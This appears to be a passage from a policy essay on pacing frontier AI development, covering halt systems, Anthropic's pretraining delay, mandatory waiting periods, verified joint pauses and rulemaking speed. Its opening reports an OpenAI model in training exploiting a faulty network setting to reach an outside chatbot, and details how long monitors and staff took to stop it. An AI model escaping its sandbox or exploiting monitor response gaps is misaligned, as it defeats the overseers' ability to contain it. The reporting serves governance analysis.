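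Companies can stop their own models faster than any government can, if they notice a problem. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after 2.5 hours. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

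OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers to internet access. The 20 September date for the incident fits OpenAI's own account better than the 2 September date in a Reuters report, which KSL published as *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The earlier date would mean the company waited 18 days before pausing.

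In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's new controls. They include a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞 explains. The system works regardless of how researchers wrote their own programs, and frontier research models also stop if the control system fails.

The 35 seconds cover only the last step. With the same 15 minutes for detection and the full 30 minutes to check the alert, the September response would have taken about 46 minutes. Further improvement would have to come mainly from faster detection and decisions, which are expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

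A company with a halt system also needs a separate way to judge when it is safe to restart. Three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL.

### Why a long delay at one company can gain little

Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said the delay of at least six weeks would give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work.

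In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run adds a median of only two to three days before dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The gain is much smaller than six weeks because Anthropic continued the rest of its research. Its staff can improve their methods during the delay and use them to train the next model.

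Competition limits the gain further. Suppose the leading company would reach a dangerous capability on day t₁ and its closest rival on day t₂. If the leader delays by d days and the rival changes nothing, the capability arrives later by

min(d, t₂ − t₁).

If the leading company would reach a capability on day 300 and its rival on day 330, a 90-day delay by the leader gives institutions only 30 more days, because the rival still reaches it on day 330. A delay by a company that was not going to be first gives them no extra time.

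*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, one US company could gain a few months at most by stopping completely. All of them together could gain up to a year, or more if Chinese developers slowed down too.

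Adding two or three days to a 12-month window leaves the 30-month law with about a 22% chance of arriving in time. Adding a year would raise that chance to 42%.

### Waiting periods and joint pauses

A waiting period can do more than delay one training run. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

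*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the effect on the arrival of superintelligence. Lifland estimated the effect on two earlier milestones.

| Wait | Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland) | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
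| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The wait applies to each new model, so the total delay can be longer than a single wait. But researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable, so each wait delays their work by less than its full length. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent evidence.

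Longer delays would require companies to act together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that everyone slowed down but gains by continuing whatever the others do. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow it.

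The main missing tool is a way to verify that AI laboratories have slowed or paused. A report summarized by Fudan University proposes that frontier laboratories in several countries pause together, but only if each can verify that the others have stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that pacing should be "predictable, verifiable" and not dependent on ad hoc decisions.

A pause also has drawbacks for people outside the companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes stopping development because it would delay benefits such as medical advances and could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would require slowing development for many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, governments would have to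 negotiate that agreement before gaining most of the extra time, and arms treaties have often taken years to negotiate.

### What deliberation is worth

Slow procedures exist partly to find mistakes, though a month of public comment was enough to expose the unworkable accuracy requirement in China's draft chatbot rules. Deliberation can also build consent, which Colorado's AI law, enacted in 37 days, lacked. It protects rights by letting people object before a rule harms them. The customers who lost access to Anthropic's models under the June 2026 emergency order could not object beforehand.

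The US AI diffusion rule is a useful test of these arguments. The Commerce Department announced it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It set three levels of restriction on exports of advanced AI chips: the United States' 18 closest partners faced few limits, most other countries faced caps, and countries such as China were largely shut out. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Export rules are exempt from notice and comment, so the department issued the rule before inviting comments.

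Nvidia and Oracle criticized the rule immediately. The European Commission also objected, because 17 of the EU's 27 members were in the middle group, so the rule divided the single market. On 13 May, 120 days after the announcement, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Companies would have had to start complying two days later, the day the comment period was due to end.

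Consultation before the diffusion rule came out would probably have brought up the European objection, and the department might then have treated the EU as a single bloc. But consultation probably wouldn't have saved the rule. The department sought comment on its 2024 proposal on reporting by AI developers, which never became final because the presidency changed hands. Its October 2022 controls on chip exports to China skipped prior comment, as the diffusion rule did, and they stayed in force after Biden left office. Support from both parties seems to have mattered more than the procedure. If the department had consulted on the diffusion rule at the usual pace, Biden would have left office before it was finished.
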